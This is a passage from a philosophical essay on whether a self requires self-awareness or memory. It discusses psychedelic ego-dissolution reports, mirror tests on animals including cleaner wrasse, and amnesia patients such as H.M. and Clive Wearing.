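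The headache is a better challenge, but Howell and Thompson describe a possible answer without committing to it. It may be a brute fact that any creature with the right concepts can ascribe its experiences to itself. I can introspect only my own headaches, so I can't mistake somebody else's for mine and don't need a mark to tell them apart.

### Reports of experience without a sense of self

One clear case of experience without any self-awareness would refute the claim that all experience includes it, but the psychiatric cases are hard to interpret. A patient known as DP could see normally but had to infer that he was the one seeing. Zahavi and Kriegel think he had lost only richer forms of self-awareness. People with depersonalisation disorder feel that their self is unreal and may describe thoughts and movements as happening without them. Alexandre Billon and Kriegel have suggested that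 these states might not be felt at all, and some patients even compare themselves to zombies. The patients can report the states, but this shows only access consciousness, meaning that the states are available for reasoning and speech.

Letheby argues that this defence fails for two fast-acting psychedelic drugs, DMT and 5-MeO-DMT. People who smoke or inject them sometimes describe losing every trace of a self during an intense and memorable experience. A research volunteer given intravenous DMT described a bright light, ecstasy and stillness, with no body and no inside or outside. The writer Michael Pollan took 5-MeO-DMT and reported that an explosion had destroyed his "I" and left only terror. He wondered whether this was death, "though there was no longer a thinker to have" the thought.

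Letheby uses these reports to pose a dilemma for Zahavi and Kriegel. If for-me-ness makes a difference to what an experience is like, Pollan's experience seems as clear an example of its absence as anyone could find. Insisting that it must have been present risks making the claim that all experience has it impossible to test. If for-me-ness makes no such difference, it isn't the feature that Zahavi and Kriegel set out to defend, and they have conceded that experience can occur without any felt self-awareness. Letheby concludes that nearly all human experiences have for-me-ness but that a few don't.

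The difficulty is in knowing what people have lost when they say that they lost their self. In a 2020 article, Millière distinguished six things that philosophers mean by self-consciousness:

- thinking of oneself as oneself;
- awareness of one's location as one's own;
- awareness of one's body as one's own;
- awareness of one's bodily actions as one's own;
- awareness of one's mental states as one's own;
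- awareness of one's mental actions as one's own.

He argued that psychedelics can disrupt some of these and leave others intact, and that some 5-MeO-DMT experiences plausibly lack all six.

Questionnaires don't make such distinctions. Researchers often use the Ego-Dissolution Inventory (Nour et al., 2016), in which respondents rate eight statements, such as "I lost all sense of ego", from 0 to 100. Day and Zahavi point out in *Psychedelic ego-dissolution* (2026) that none of the items explains what "self" or "ego" means. A high score could come from someone who forgot her life story, someone who stopped feeling her body, or someone who lost all awareness of herself. Day and Zahavi also cite a clinical study of 5-MeO-DMT in which Ermakova and colleagues found that people on high doses generally kept a sense of self. Only a few reported that it had dissolved completely, and the researchers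 didn't specify what complete dissolution involved.

### The 2026 analysis of trip reports

Letheby quoted short extracts from four reports, two of them about 5-MeO-DMT, and Millière quoted short extracts from 23, of which 19 were about that drug. Day and Zahavi collected every 5-MeO-DMT report on Erowid, a public online archive of drug experiences. They dropped three that contained no first-person description and added two published accounts that Letheby and Millière had cited, for a total of 411 reports.

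Day read the reports and separated direct descriptions of the experience from later interpretation. He then labelled every change to consciousness described in them and sorted the losses of self-awareness using Millière's six notions. Zahavi reviewed the labels. They found descriptions of ego dissolution in 223 of the 411 reports (54%). The table gives the share of all reports that describe each kind of change. One report can count in several rows.

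| Change in self-awareness | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Loss of thinking of oneself as oneself | 5.6% |
| Loss of ownership or control of one's thoughts | 2.2% |
| Loss of one's location in space or time | 15.6% |
| Loss of ownership or control of one's body | 9.5% |
| A stronger or expanded sense of self | 12.9% |
| "Radically minimal" self-awareness | 16.8% |

Day and Zahavi agree with Millière that people can lose all six kinds of self-awareness on his list, but they think a bare self-awareness remains. In their view, the 69 reports in the last row describe people who are still aware of themselves but no longer know who they are, because they have no sense of their name, body, place or history. They compare this to waking up in a dark room with complete amnesia, unable to move. One person wrote of the experience, "I most certainly did not know what 'me' was". Another wrote "my(?)self"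 and "she/I(?)", as if unsure whom the words referred to.

Day and Zahavi think their interpretation explains details that Letheby and Millière passed over. Millière took the fact that some people avoid the word "I" in their reports as evidence that there was no self to refer to. People might equally avoid it because they couldn't tell who "I" was. Pollan described the ego as an "inner neurotic" that wants to control the mind and keeps us busy with getting ahead and being liked. Someone could lose that ego and still have for-me-ness. This is a strong point against Letheby, who relied on Pollan's report more than any other.

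Day and Zahavi's appeal to emotion is weaker. They ask how people could feel terror or bliss unless the experience mattered to someone. That is a good reason to think the terror had a subject. But a subject can be terrified without being aware of itself as the one who is terrified, so the terror doesn't show that for-me-ness in the robust sense was present.

The 16.8% figure reflects how Day and Zahavi described reports of extreme ego dissolution, not how many people said that they kept a bare self-awareness. Letheby could describe many of the same reports as selfless, and the only person who checked Day's labels was Zahavi, whose own theory was at stake. Day and Zahavi also hold that if for-me-ness is essential to consciousness, then all conscious states have it a priori, and they call it misguided to look for exceptions in the evidence. On that approach no report could have counted against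 them, which was Letheby's complaint. They have given good reasons to doubt that the reports describe experience with no self-awareness at all, but no evidence that every experience has it.

### The limits of memory

People write these reports after the drug has worn off, and many say that they can't properly describe, understand or even remember the experience. Pollan wrote that words failed him and that he was "grasping at metaphor". Failing to remember a sense of self is also different from remembering that there was none. If I can't recall a clock in the room where I had lunch, it doesn't follow that I remember a room without a clock.

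Some 5-MeO-DMT users may have been unconscious at the peak of the experience and remember only going under and coming back. Letheby finds this implausible for the volunteer who remembered white light and ecstasy, but he admits that it is initially more plausible for people who describe a void. He replies that an experience can lose all its usual contents and still be an experience, and that users typically insist this is what happened to them.

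Letheby also replies to the worry that people make up the loss of self afterwards. Studies have linked reports of ego dissolution to changes in two brain networks, the default mode network and the salience network, which other research connects with the sense of self. This makes it more likely that people's sense of self changed during the experience. But Letheby concedes that the brain mechanisms of self-awareness are controversial. We also couldn't tell from a change in these networks whether someone had lost her sense of her own history or the more basic awareness that Zahavi has in mind.

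The reports can seem self-refuting, because Pollan remembers the episode as something that happened to *him* and writes that "I remained conscious". Some defenders of the robust reading argue similarly about memory in general. When I remember last night's concert, I remember hearing the music as well as the music itself. They claim that I can remember only what I was aware of, so I must have been aware of my hearing at the time.

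Millière answers that remembering a chord and remembering one's experience of the chord are the same act described in two ways. Most modern accounts also treat memory as partly a reconstruction, in which imagination fills in the details. The sense that a memory comes from one's own past may arise during recall, from cues such as how detailed the memory is. So Pollan's use of "I" could come from the act of remembering, or from English grammar, and it doesn't prove that he was aware of himself at the time. But his impression that there was no thinker could also come from reconstruction.

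The Erowid reports are also anonymous, nobody verified the doses, and 100 of the reports involve other drugs. Day and Zahavi acknowledge that they couldn't ask what the writers meant by "ego", and they recommend interviews. Interviews would clear up some of the ambiguity, but they can't recover anything a person never stored in memory.

### The dilemma for the experiential view

On the experiential view, a self may or may not have self-awareness. If every experience has for-me-ness, and for-me-ness is a kind of self-awareness, then this claim is false. A defender can repair it by saying that only *reflective* self-awareness is optional. This is a small change, because for-me-ness requires no concepts and no ability to think about oneself. The defender could then also answer critics who say that a mere subject might lack the self-awareness that a self needs, by replying that there are no such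 subjects.

If some experiences lack for-me-ness, the list can stay as it is, but the defender can no longer argue that having an experience makes something a self *by* making it aware of itself. If Letheby is right about Pollan's experience, Zahavi's minimal self would have been absent at its height, and so would the self that Schmidt describes, which consists in experiencing oneself. The defender would have to say instead, as Strawson does, that being a subject is enough to be a self.

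On the modest reading of for-me-ness, every experience very probably has it, because this means little more than that the experience is like something for the one who has it. For the same reason, the modest reading gives the defender no new argument. Someone who doubts that a mere subject is a self already knows that its experiences are like something for it. The Buddhist scholar Matthew MacKenzie, whom Day and Zahavi discuss, accepts that every experience involves a minimal subjectivity but denies that this is enough for selfhood. He thinks a self also needs ownership, agency and the capacity to value things.

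For-me-ness in the robust sense would help defenders of the experiential view much more, but nobody has shown that all experiences have it. Zahavi's central argument shows at most that some do, and the drug reports are too ambiguous to settle the matter. The claim is too uncertain to rest the experiential view on, so defenders of the view do better to argue directly that a creature can be a self without being aware of itself.

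## Animals, infants and the requirement of reflective self-awareness

Newborn babies and animals are the obvious candidates for selves that are not aware of themselves. Many philosophers would deny that these are selves, because they think a self must have reflective self-awareness, the ability to think of itself *as* itself.

In *Cartesianism and the First-Person Perspective*, Lynne Rudder Baker distinguishes two stages of what she calls the first-person perspective. At the rudimentary stage, a conscious subject perceives the world and acts in it from its own point of view, without using concepts. Human infants can do this, and so can dogs, cows, horses and perhaps all mammals. At the robust stage, a subject can think of herself without picking herself out by a name, a description or a phrase like "that woman". If amnesia made Baker forget that she was Lynne Baker, she could still wonder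 how she was going to die.

Baker's *Beyond the Cartesian Self* gives the example of a niece who, at her second birthday party, caught her cousin emptying her toybox and shouted, "Dammit, Donald, mine!" The girl knew that she herself owned the toys, and Baker thinks only language users can have such thoughts. Nobody can think just "I", so the girl has to think something about herself, such as that she wants more toys, and for that she needs the concept of a toy. Having a concept requires a difference between applying it correctly and incorrectly, and Baker follows Wittgenstein in holding that only a shared language provides that difference. This last step is open to doubt, because a monkey that flees from a stick it took for a snake seems to have made a mistake even though no one is there to correct it.

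Baker's theory is about persons, and she calls any appeal to a self "gratuitous". But a critic of the experiential view can borrow her robust stage as a condition on selves. One reason to do so appears in Rowlands (2019), *Are Animals Persons*, which discusses Locke's definition of a person. Considering oneself the same thinking thing at different times may be what unifies a mental life. But a mouse can presumably hear a cat while its paw hurts, and it is hard to see why the sound and the pain would need a thought to join them.

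### A newborn in pain

In *Animal Self-Awareness*, David DeGrazia describes a newborn who can feel pain but is not yet self-aware. She isn't aware *that* she is in pain, because she has no idea of herself as a separate being who has feelings. Her pain still seems to be hers, and a nurse who relieves it has helped someone. The same goes for a mouse, which may never learn to think about itself.

A critic could deny that the newborn feels anything, but few people would believe this. The critic could also say that the pain is nobody's, but then they would have to defend ownerless experience. The more sensible reply is to agree that the newborn is a subject of experience but deny that she is a self. The critic then has to explain how this fits with the common belief that each of us was once a newborn. If I am a self, and a self can't exist without reflective self-awareness, then I began to exist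 some time after my mother gave birth.

Baker avoids this result for persons. A healthy baby can't ride a bicycle, but she has what Baker calls a remote capacity to ride one, meaning that she can learn to. A human infant likewise has a remote capacity for the robust first-person perspective, so Baker counts her as a person even if she never develops that perspective. Chimpanzees have the rudimentary perspective but not the remote capacity for the robust one, so they aren't persons. If dogs learned to talk and to think of themselves in the first person, Baker says, a new kind of entity would exist, the canine-person.

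Baker's appeal to a remote capacity makes newborns persons and excludes mice, but it doesn't help someone who thinks selves must be reflective. A remote capacity concerns what the baby may be able to do later. If she and a mouse are in similar pain now, her better prospects don't make it any more true that someone is in pain in her case than in the mouse's. Baker also allows a person to exist for years, or for a whole life, without ever thinking of herself as herself, which the requirement was supposed to rule out.

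It is also unclear when a child first meets the requirement. Stephen Langfur's *Cogitor ergo sum* treats coyness as a sign of self-awareness, and the psychologist Vasudevi Reddy saw it in infants of two or three months, who smiled while turning their heads away and curving their arms in front of their faces. Baker's niece was two when she shouted "mine". DeGrazia thinks children begin to see their lives as something like a story at three or four. These are different abilities, and a critic has to say which of them a self needs.

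### Kinds and degrees of self-awareness

DeGrazia rejects the common assumption that self-awareness is a single thing that only humans and a few other species have. In earlier work he distinguished bodily, social and introspective self-awareness, and his later chapter adds narrative identity, or life story.

Bodily self-awareness means being aware of one's body as separate from its surroundings and under one's own control. An infant who grabs her foot feels something in both the hand and the foot, but when she grabs a block she feels something only in the hand. She gradually learns from such experiments that the foot is part of her. DeGrazia also attributes this kind of awareness to a dog that remembers leaving a bone in the yard and runs out through the dog door to get it. He argues that at least reptiles, birds and mammals have it.

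Social self-awareness is awareness of one's place in a group. Vervet monkeys know who is related to whom and who outranks whom, and an ape that helps an ally in a fight has to keep track of its own alliances. DeGrazia thinks many mammals have it.

Introspective awareness is awareness of one's own mental states. In experiments by David Smith and colleagues, monkeys used a joystick to answer questions about visual patterns, getting food for a correct answer and an irritating delay for a wrong one. They could also choose "pass" to go straight to the next question, and they often did so when the question was hard. This suggests that they knew when they were unsure, but they might have passed by default when two answers attracted them equally. In later versions, the food and the delays came only after a series of questions, and monkeys that had learned to pass in perception tests also passed in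 memory tests. DeGrazia takes these results to support introspection in monkeys.

Self-awareness also seems to come in degrees within each kind. Browning and Veit's *Self-Awareness and Personhood in Non-Human Animals* (2025) recommends asking how self-aware an animal is, and in which ways, instead of whether it is. Monica Meijsing's *The Development of the First-Person Perspective* similarly offers a gradual, evolutionary account of persons in place of Baker's claim that they form a separate category of being.

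Anyone who requires self-awareness therefore faces a dilemma. If bodily self-awareness is enough, snakes and mice probably qualify, and the requirement excludes few of the animals that the experiential view includes. If a self needs Baker's robust perspective, the requirement excludes newborns. A critic could choose an intermediate standard, but would need a reason not to set it a little higher or lower.

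### The mirror test

The best-known test of self-awareness in animals comes from the psychologist Gordon Gallup, who published his experiments on chimpanzees in 1970. In the usual version, researchers let an animal get used to a mirror. They then anaesthetise it and put an odourless mark that it can't feel somewhere it can see only in the mirror, such as its forehead. When it wakes up, they watch whether it touches the mark, first without the mirror and then with it. An animal passes if it uses the reflection to find the mark. Chimpanzees passed, but macaques did not.

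The most surprising animal to pass the mark test is the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish. In *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications* (2019), Kohda, Hotta and colleagues put ten wrasses in front of mirrors. Seven first attacked their reflections, then moved in unusual ways, such as swimming upside down, and finally spent time near the mirror without fighting. The researchers injected a brown mark resembling a parasite under the skin. Three of the four fish marked on the throat scraped their throats on a surface after swimming up to the mirror. They didn't when the mark was transparent or there was no mirror.

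The primatologist Frans de Waal (2019), in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, was not convinced. Many fish scrape themselves in a fixed way, so scraping is weaker evidence than a chimpanzee's exploration of its own mouth. The injection may also have hurt or itched. Macaques that normally fail the test use a mirror to groom around a head implant, perhaps because they can feel the implant as well as see it.

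Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022), in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, tested 14 more wrasses, and all of them scraped the brown mark, but only with a mirror. That made 17 passes out of 18. The paper compares this with the results for other species:

| Species | Animals tested | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 97 | about 40% |
| Cleaner wrasse | 18 | 94% |
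| Gorilla | 15 | 30% |
| Orangutan | 6 | 50% |
| Magpie | 5 | 40% |
| Bottlenose dolphin | 4 | 100% |
| Asian elephant | 3 | 30% |

The team also tried to rule out simpler explanations. Six fish ignored blue and green marks but scraped brown ones, although the injection was the same. When six fish with brown marks saw another marked fish through glass, none scraped.

*On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* (Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary, 2025) describes a later experiment that showed photographs to unmarked wrasses that had already passed the test. The fish scraped their throats when they saw a picture of themselves with a brown mark, but not when they saw a stranger with one. These fish had no injection to feel, so de Waal's worry about irritation doesn't apply to this result.

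The evidence on how quickly the fish recognise themselves is less clear. Gallup's two chimpanzees with no experience of mirrors ignored their marks for the 30 minutes he tested them, and researchers have treated such failures as a sign that the test works. In the 2022 study, however, five of nine inexperienced wrasses scraped within two hours, and the researchers expected sceptics to use this against them. In *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) got a similar result with six of nine fish, and interpreted it as evidence that wrasses already have a sense of self before they see a mirror. The fish started scraping only after they had stopped testing how the reflection moved, which fits that interpretation. But if both quick and slow passes count as evidence of self-recognition, speed can't be strong evidence either way.

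### What a pass or a failure shows

An animal can fail the mirror test for reasons that have nothing to do with whether it is a subject. Gorillas avoid looking at each other's faces, so they may never learn what a mirror does. Dogs care more about smells, and they spend longer sniffing their own urine when someone has added a new odour to it. About 65% of human infants pass by the age of 18 months, and some never pass, but nobody concludes that those who fail feel nothing. The same wrasses failed with a green mark and passed with a brown one, although the colour of the mark has no bearing on whether they are subjects.

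A pass is harder to interpret. The psychologist Alain Morin argues that an animal could pass just by noticing that the image moves when it does. The wrasses can't have recognised photographs of themselves this way, because photographs don't move, and Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary conclude that the fish have a mental image of their own faces. If so, a wrasse may connect the image with itself much as Mach eventually did with his reflection, but without language. This counts somewhat against Baker's view. A sceptic could reply that the fish had learned from the mirror that a spot on that face goes with a spot on its own throat, which falls well short of thinking "that's me".

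Neither interpretation tells us directly whether the fish feels anything. An animal can use information to recognise itself, and whether it has experience is a further question. Browning and Veit argue that people came to treat the mirror test as a test of consciousness because they used "consciousness" to mean self-awareness. Self-recognition might still be indirect evidence of experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* entry makes a similar point about access consciousness by comparing it to fever, which can be evidence of influenza without being the same thing. A critic who used the mirror test to decide which animals are selves would have to count a wrasse as a self but not an untrained macaque, which is a strange result whatever one thinks a self is.

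### Whether suffering matters without self-awareness

Some people accept that animals suffer but think their suffering matters little, or not at all, if they aren't aware of themselves. Browning and Veit discuss this idea because theologians could use it to explain why a good God permits animal suffering. The idea has roots in Thomas Aquinas, who followed Aristotle in distinguishing a sensitive soul, which animals share with us, from a rational soul, which they lack.

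Browning and Veit reply that all suffering matters because it matters to the animal that experiences it. They add that requiring self-awareness or personhood would exclude some human beings whose suffering plainly counts. If all human suffering matters, they argue, animal suffering must matter too. This last step assumes that human suffering matters because of the suffering itself rather than the sufferer's species. An opponent who cares about species could reject that assumption, but would also have to give up self-awareness as the explanation of why suffering matters.

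They do think self-awareness can make a moral difference. A self-aware animal can probably suffer from shame, guilt, loneliness and hopelessness as well as from pain and hunger. One that recognises suffering in others may be distressed by it. Premature death deprives any sentient animal of good experiences, and it also thwarts the plans of an animal that thinks about its future. Some philosophers, such as Jeff McMahan, think persons have special rights in addition to the protection all sentient creatures deserve.

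This supports the experiential view as a claim about which things have interests. But Browning and Veit's argument requires only a subject that suffers. They don't call the animals selves, and they define consciousness as something that "can but need not involve the experience of a self".

### Worms, insects and the octopus

The experiential view faces the opposite complaint too, that it admits too much. If a worm feels anything at all, it is a self.

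How many animals this includes depends on which ones have experience, and researchers disagree. Michael Cabanac and colleagues propose that experience first evolved in the early ancestors of reptiles, birds and mammals. In their trials, reptiles learned to avoid a pleasant-tasting food that had given them indigestion, but amphibians did not. DeGrazia cites an old experiment on frogs, which use one visual pathway to catch prey and another to get round obstacles. After a researcher rewired its brain, one frog confused left and right when snapping at prey but not when walking round barriers, so it seems to lack a unified view of its surroundings.

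Others attribute experience to a wider range of animals. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argue that insects are conscious because their brains, like the vertebrate midbrain, build a unified model of the animal moving through space. DeGrazia regards insect consciousness as an open question. Peter Godfrey-Smith (2017), in *Animal Evolution and Subjective Experience*, thinks there is probably something it feels like to be a bee, a crab or an octopus. He is more cautious about simpler animals, but he suspects that experience diminishes gradually, because the abilities that seem relevant to it do. Even nematode worms, with 302 neurons, have a circuit that helps them distinguish the effects of their own movements from changes in the world.

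No test can currently settle whether a creature has experience. According to the encyclopedia entry, scientists look for markers of consciousness, such as certain kinds of learning, much as people identified gold by its shine before they knew its atomic structure. Markers make experience more likely without proving it, and researchers with different theories choose different markers. We therefore can't use the experiential view to list the selves. If Godfrey-Smith is right that experience is a matter of degree, there may also be animals for which "Is it a self?" has no definite answer, just as there is no definite answer to whether some men are bald.

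Requiring self-awareness rather than experience doesn't guarantee that fewer animals will count as selves. Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary suggest that the simplest kind of self-awareness, keeping track of one's own movements, may go back to the first animals with central nervous systems. By that standard, nematodes would be selves even if they felt nothing. Excluding them would require a more demanding kind of self-awareness, which might also exclude babies.

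The octopus raises a different difficulty, because it is unclear how many subjects it contains. It has about half a billion neurons, most of them in its arms. Godfrey-Smith says that what the arms sense seems to have some effects within the arm and others on the whole animal, which bears on whether the octopus has an integrated self. He also observes that octopuses can "pull themselves together" and act as attentive individuals. There might be one subject in an octopus, or a central one and several simpler ones in the arms, or a number that changes with what the animal is doing. The experiential view counts selves by counting subjects, so the number of selves is uncertain too, as it is for human patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated. A critic who requires reflective self-awareness can say that the octopus contains no selves, but that would not settle how many subjects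 feel pain when one of its arms is injured.

A defender of the experiential view can reply that a worm or a bee would be a very simple self, with no opinions, no plans and no idea that it exists. The claim sounds absurd because "self" makes us think of human selves. Godfrey-Smith notices the same problem with "consciousness". People agree to use the word for any feeling, however faint, but its richer associations soon return.

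Critics can answer that "subject" already means a thing that merely has experiences. Calling the worm a self tells us nothing new about it and leaves us without a word for creatures that know they exist. This objection seems right about worms, because once both sides agree on what the worm feels and how much that matters, they can disagree only about vocabulary.

The dispute is more substantive when it concerns what we are. If only a subject that can think about itself is a self, a newborn is not yet a self, but she is already one of us. The same individual later learns to think about herself, so our existence doesn't depend on that ability. This counts against the view that we are fundamentally reflectively self-aware beings. It doesn't establish the experiential view, though, because an animalist can also say that each of us was once a newborn.

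## Memory loss and the requirement of memory

The newborn who later learns to think about herself will remember nothing of her first weeks. On the experiential view, this does not affect whether she was a self then, because a self can exist without memory. Locke and his followers think memory matters much more, but they were asking what makes someone the same person as an earlier one. Something could be a self today whatever it was yesterday, so the claim that a self must have memories is different from the claim that memories make it the same self over time. Patients with amnesia are relevant to both claims.

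### Locke's criterion and its critics

Most philosophers read Locke as holding that I am the same person as someone in the past if and only if I remember that person's experiences. The idea is intuitive. Klein and Nichols (2012), in *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity*, give the example that I think I was the awkward adolescent at my first kiss because I remember the kiss.

In 1785 Thomas Reid objected to Locke's memory criterion with the story of a brave officer. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard. As a young officer he captures an enemy flag, and he still remembers the flogging. As an old general he remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. On Locke's criterion the general is the officer, and the officer is the boy. Identity is transitive, meaning that if A is B and B is C, then A is C, so the general must be the boy. But the general doesn't remember the flogging,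 so the same criterion also implies that he is not the boy, which is a contradiction.

Locke's followers have a good answer to this, which is that the general doesn't have to remember the flogging as long as he remembers the experiences of someone who remembered it. A chain of overlapping memories can then preserve identity.

Joseph Butler had already raised a different objection in 1736, that explaining sameness of person in terms of memory is circular. People can remember only their own experiences. A man who seems to remember commanding the French army at Waterloo doesn't really remember it, however vivid his impression, because he didn't do it. An impression counts as a memory only if the person who has it also had the experience, so memory presupposes the sameness of person it is supposed to explain.

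Sydney Shoemaker suggested a way out in 1970, which was to replace memory with something very similar that doesn't presuppose identity. Derek Parfit's well-known version, from 1984, calls it quasi-memory. Parfit counts a quasi-memory as accurate when it meets three conditions:

1. It seems to me that I remember a certain experience from the inside.
2. Somebody, not necessarily me, really had that experience.
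3. The experience caused my apparent memory in the right kind of way.

The first condition separates quasi-memory from merely knowing that something happened. The second excludes impressions of things that nobody ever experienced. The third excludes coincidences. The would-be Napoleon's impression might match something Napoleon saw, but it doesn't come from Napoleon's seeing it.

The phrase "in the right kind of way" is needed because of cases like one that Roache discusses in *Memory and Mineness in Personal Identity*. The neurologist Oliver Sacks vividly remembered a bomb falling near his family's house during the Second World War. His brother Michael told him that the two of them had been away at the time, and that their brother David had described the bomb in a letter. So Sacks seemed to remember an event that David had experienced, and his impression depended causally on David's experience.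 But the connection ran through a letter and Sacks's own imagination, which is the wrong kind of way. A trace that the experience itself left in the brain would be the right kind.

The three conditions for quasi-memory do not require that the remembered experience was one's own. If surgeons could copy a memory trace from David's brain into Oliver's, Oliver would have a quasi-memory of David's experience. An ordinary memory is a quasi-memory of one's own experience. A follower of Locke can then say that personal identity consists in chains of quasi-memory, probably with further conditions, such as that only one later person has those quasi-memories.

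### Testing the requirement on patients

The philosopher Carl Craver found a way to test the claim that a self needs memory. People who believe it usually reason that episodic memory is necessary for some capacity X, such as knowing one's own character or caring about one's future, and that X is necessary for being a self. One clear case of a patient who has X but no episodic memory is enough to refute the first step. A patient who lacks both is much weaker evidence for it, because brain injuries rarely destroy only one capacity.

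Craver worked with Kent Cochrane, a Canadian known in the literature as K.C., who had a motorcycle accident in 1981 at the age of 30. Gao, Keith and colleagues (2020) examined his brain after he died and reported the results in *Neuropathology of a remarkable case of memory impairment informs human memory*. His hippocampus, on which episodic memory depends, was 91% smaller on the right and 83% smaller on the left than in healthy people his age. K.C. couldn't recollect events from any part of his life. Given a family photograph from before the accident, he could name the people in it but not describe what had happened that day. He could still play chess and the piano and find his way around his old neighbourhood.

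The table lists some capacities that people might think a self needs, with what researchers found in K.C. The findings come mostly from Gao and colleagues and from *Those with episodic amnesia are not 'stuck in time'*, a Washington University in St. Louis article on Craver's research.

| Capacity | K.C. |
|---|---|
| Knowing one's own character | His ratings of his own traits largely matched his mother's ratings of him |
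| Understanding time | He could put events from his life in order and knew that nobody can change the past |
| Taking the future into account | He would give up a small reward now for a larger one later |
| Understanding other people's thoughts and feelings | He did as well as healthy people on standard tests |
| Imagining one's own future | He couldn't |

The accident had changed K.C.'s personality, and Gao and colleagues list his knowledge of his own traits as one of the few things he learned afterwards. So he wasn't just repeating an old description of himself. When he put events in order, he presumably relied on facts he knew about his life, since he couldn't relive the events.

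The last row troubles people because it might suggest that K.C. had no future from his own point of view, and so wasn't a self in the full sense. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked him what he would do tomorrow, K.C. couldn't answer and described his state of mind as "blank". But he also couldn't retell in any detail the fairy tales and Bible stories he had once known well. He may have lost the ability to construct detailed scenes of any kind, in which case his blank answer tells us little about his relationship to his own future. He also scored as low as possible on a measure of living for pleasure. Gao and colleagues allow that he may have made decisions about later rewards differently from other people, since he couldn't picture himself enjoying them.

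After a cardiac arrest that probably starved his brain of oxygen, a patient known as D.B. couldn't recollect a single event. Klein and Nichols report that he could still describe his own character but was "unaware that he had a past". They conclude that episodic memory seems essential for a sense of being the same person over time. Even if they are right, concluding that D.B. was no longer a self requires the further assumption that a self needs a sense of its own past. But D.B. could presumably still be hurt, and he could still say what he was like, so it is hard to say who he was describing if no self was there.

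### H.M. and the overlapping chain

Henry Molaison, or H.M., had suffered epileptic attacks for 17 years when a surgeon removed the inner part of the temporal lobe on both sides of his brain. Corkin (2013), in *The Nature of Amnesia*, describes the dense amnesia that followed, which began when he was 27. He couldn't form new episodic memories, and he didn't know whether his parents were alive. But he loved telling people about the guns he had as a boy in Connecticut, including a rifle with a scope, and he clearly took himself to be that boy. He also had some grasp of his situation. Munoz (2014), writing for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, records what he told one researcher about their years together: "I'm living and you're learning."

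Locke's criterion does not make H.M. a new person every day, even though on Tuesday he remembered nothing of Monday. The man on Monday and the man on Tuesday both remembered being the boy with the rifle. If each of them is the boy, then they are the same person.

This does not help D.B., because he remembered no events at all. If only episodic memories count, the man with a headache at noon and the man with a headache at three o'clock would be different people, even if the headache never stopped. Most modern followers of Locke would find this absurd too, so they also count other psychological links, such as lasting beliefs, intentions and traits of character. Roache cites Shoemaker's view that memory is just one important case of keeping the mental states one has acquired. Counting these other links makes the theory much more plausible, but memory of past events is then no longer essential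 to it.

### Patients with only seconds of memory

The most extreme case in the literature is also the least certain. A 24-year-old skilled worker at a German iron foundry lost consciousness at work, apparently because of a gas leak. Ernst Grünthal and Gustav Störring studied him for years and called him B. In *Remembering Mr B*, Craver, Graham and Rosenbaum (2014) give his name as Franz Breundl and report Störring's diagnosis that he could retain nothing in consciousness for longer than two seconds. Klein and Nichols put the limit at one second, but they say B reportedly still had a sense of himself as a continuous being. B once fled a hospital room that he had reason to fear, although on Störring's diagnosis he couldn't have kept the reason in mind.

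That episode could mean that some memory of the danger influenced B without his being aware of it, or that his memory loss was less complete than Störring believed. Through the 1950s psychiatrists repeatedly debated in print whether B's amnesia came from brain damage or from psychological causes, which they called hysteria. Zangwill reviewed the dispute in *The Grünthal-Störring Case of Amnesic Syndrome* (1967). The psychiatrist Milo Tyndel, in a letter also titled *The Grunthal-Storring Case of Amnesic Syndrome* (1967), quotes Zangwill's suggestion that gas poisoning first left B genuinely confused, and that a hysterical exaggeration of the memory loss grew out of this confusion. Tyndel speculated further that B may have needed an escape, because he was a practising Catholic with a venereal disease and was engaged to a much older woman. Even without that speculation, the diagnosis is uncertain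 enough that no argument should rest on B alone.

Clive Wearing's case is better evidence. He was an eminent English musician until a brain infection in 1985 left him with a memory span of seconds and destroyed nearly all his memories of the past. *The Abyss* (Sacks, 2007) describes him, drawing on a memoir by his wife, Deborah, and on Sacks's own visit. Deborah once found him holding a chocolate in one palm and repeatedly covering it with his other hand. He could feel that it wasn't moving, yet whenever he lifted his hand he was astonished to see what he took to be a new one. He also kept a journal in which he wrote every few minutes that he was now awake for the first time, crossing out earlier entries where he had written the same thing.

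Wearing was plainly a subject of experience throughout. In the early years he was terrified, and when Deborah came to see him, he ran to her sobbing. He did not need to remember his past to be frightened for himself. He sincerely insisted that he had been unconscious until a moment before and that it was "like being dead", but he was wrong, because he had been awake and talking. When people's memory fails, their reports that they experienced nothing earlier are weak evidence that they were not conscious then.

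### What kinds of memory survived

These cases are strong evidence that a self can exist at a given moment without episodic memory. They don't show that a self can exist without any memory, because all of the patients kept a good deal of theirs.

H.M. learned new skills through practice he never remembered. Wearing could conduct a choir and play the organ, and when he made coffee he went straight to the cups, though he couldn't say where they were. He lost much of his general knowledge, but not his languages. Even his emotional life had some continuity, since the despair of his first years gradually gave way to a calmer and more sociable mood. Sacks also retells how the Swiss physician Édouard Claparède hid a pin in his hand and pricked a woman with severe amnesia as they shook hands. Afterwards she refused to shake his hand, and her only explanation was that people sometimes hide pins in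 their hands.

So a critic can retreat to the claim that a self needs memory of some kind. No adult patient's case could easily refute this, because somebody who had lost every skill, habit, word and fact couldn't describe what it was like, and we would struggle to tell whether they had any experience at all.

Another reason for caution is that all these patients grew up with functioning memories, so their cases show at most that someone can keep a capacity after losing episodic memory. They may have needed episodic memory to acquire the capacity. Roache similarly cautions against drawing general conclusions from a brief disorder in a man whose memory had worked well for 43 years. But episodic memory develops relatively late in childhood, and a baby can be in pain long before it does, so the bare ability to have experiences seems not to require episodic memory even at the start.

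### R.B., whose memories did not seem to be his

In 2002 a car hit R.B., an engineer, while he was riding his bike. Two months after leaving hospital he could answer questions about his earlier life and call up scenes from it at will, and other people confirmed that the events he described had happened. But the scenes didn't feel like his own past. He said that picturing a family trip to the beach in New London was like "looking at a photo of someone else's vacation". His memories of events since the accident felt normal. Over about eight months he came to "own" all the older memories again, one at a time and in no particular order.

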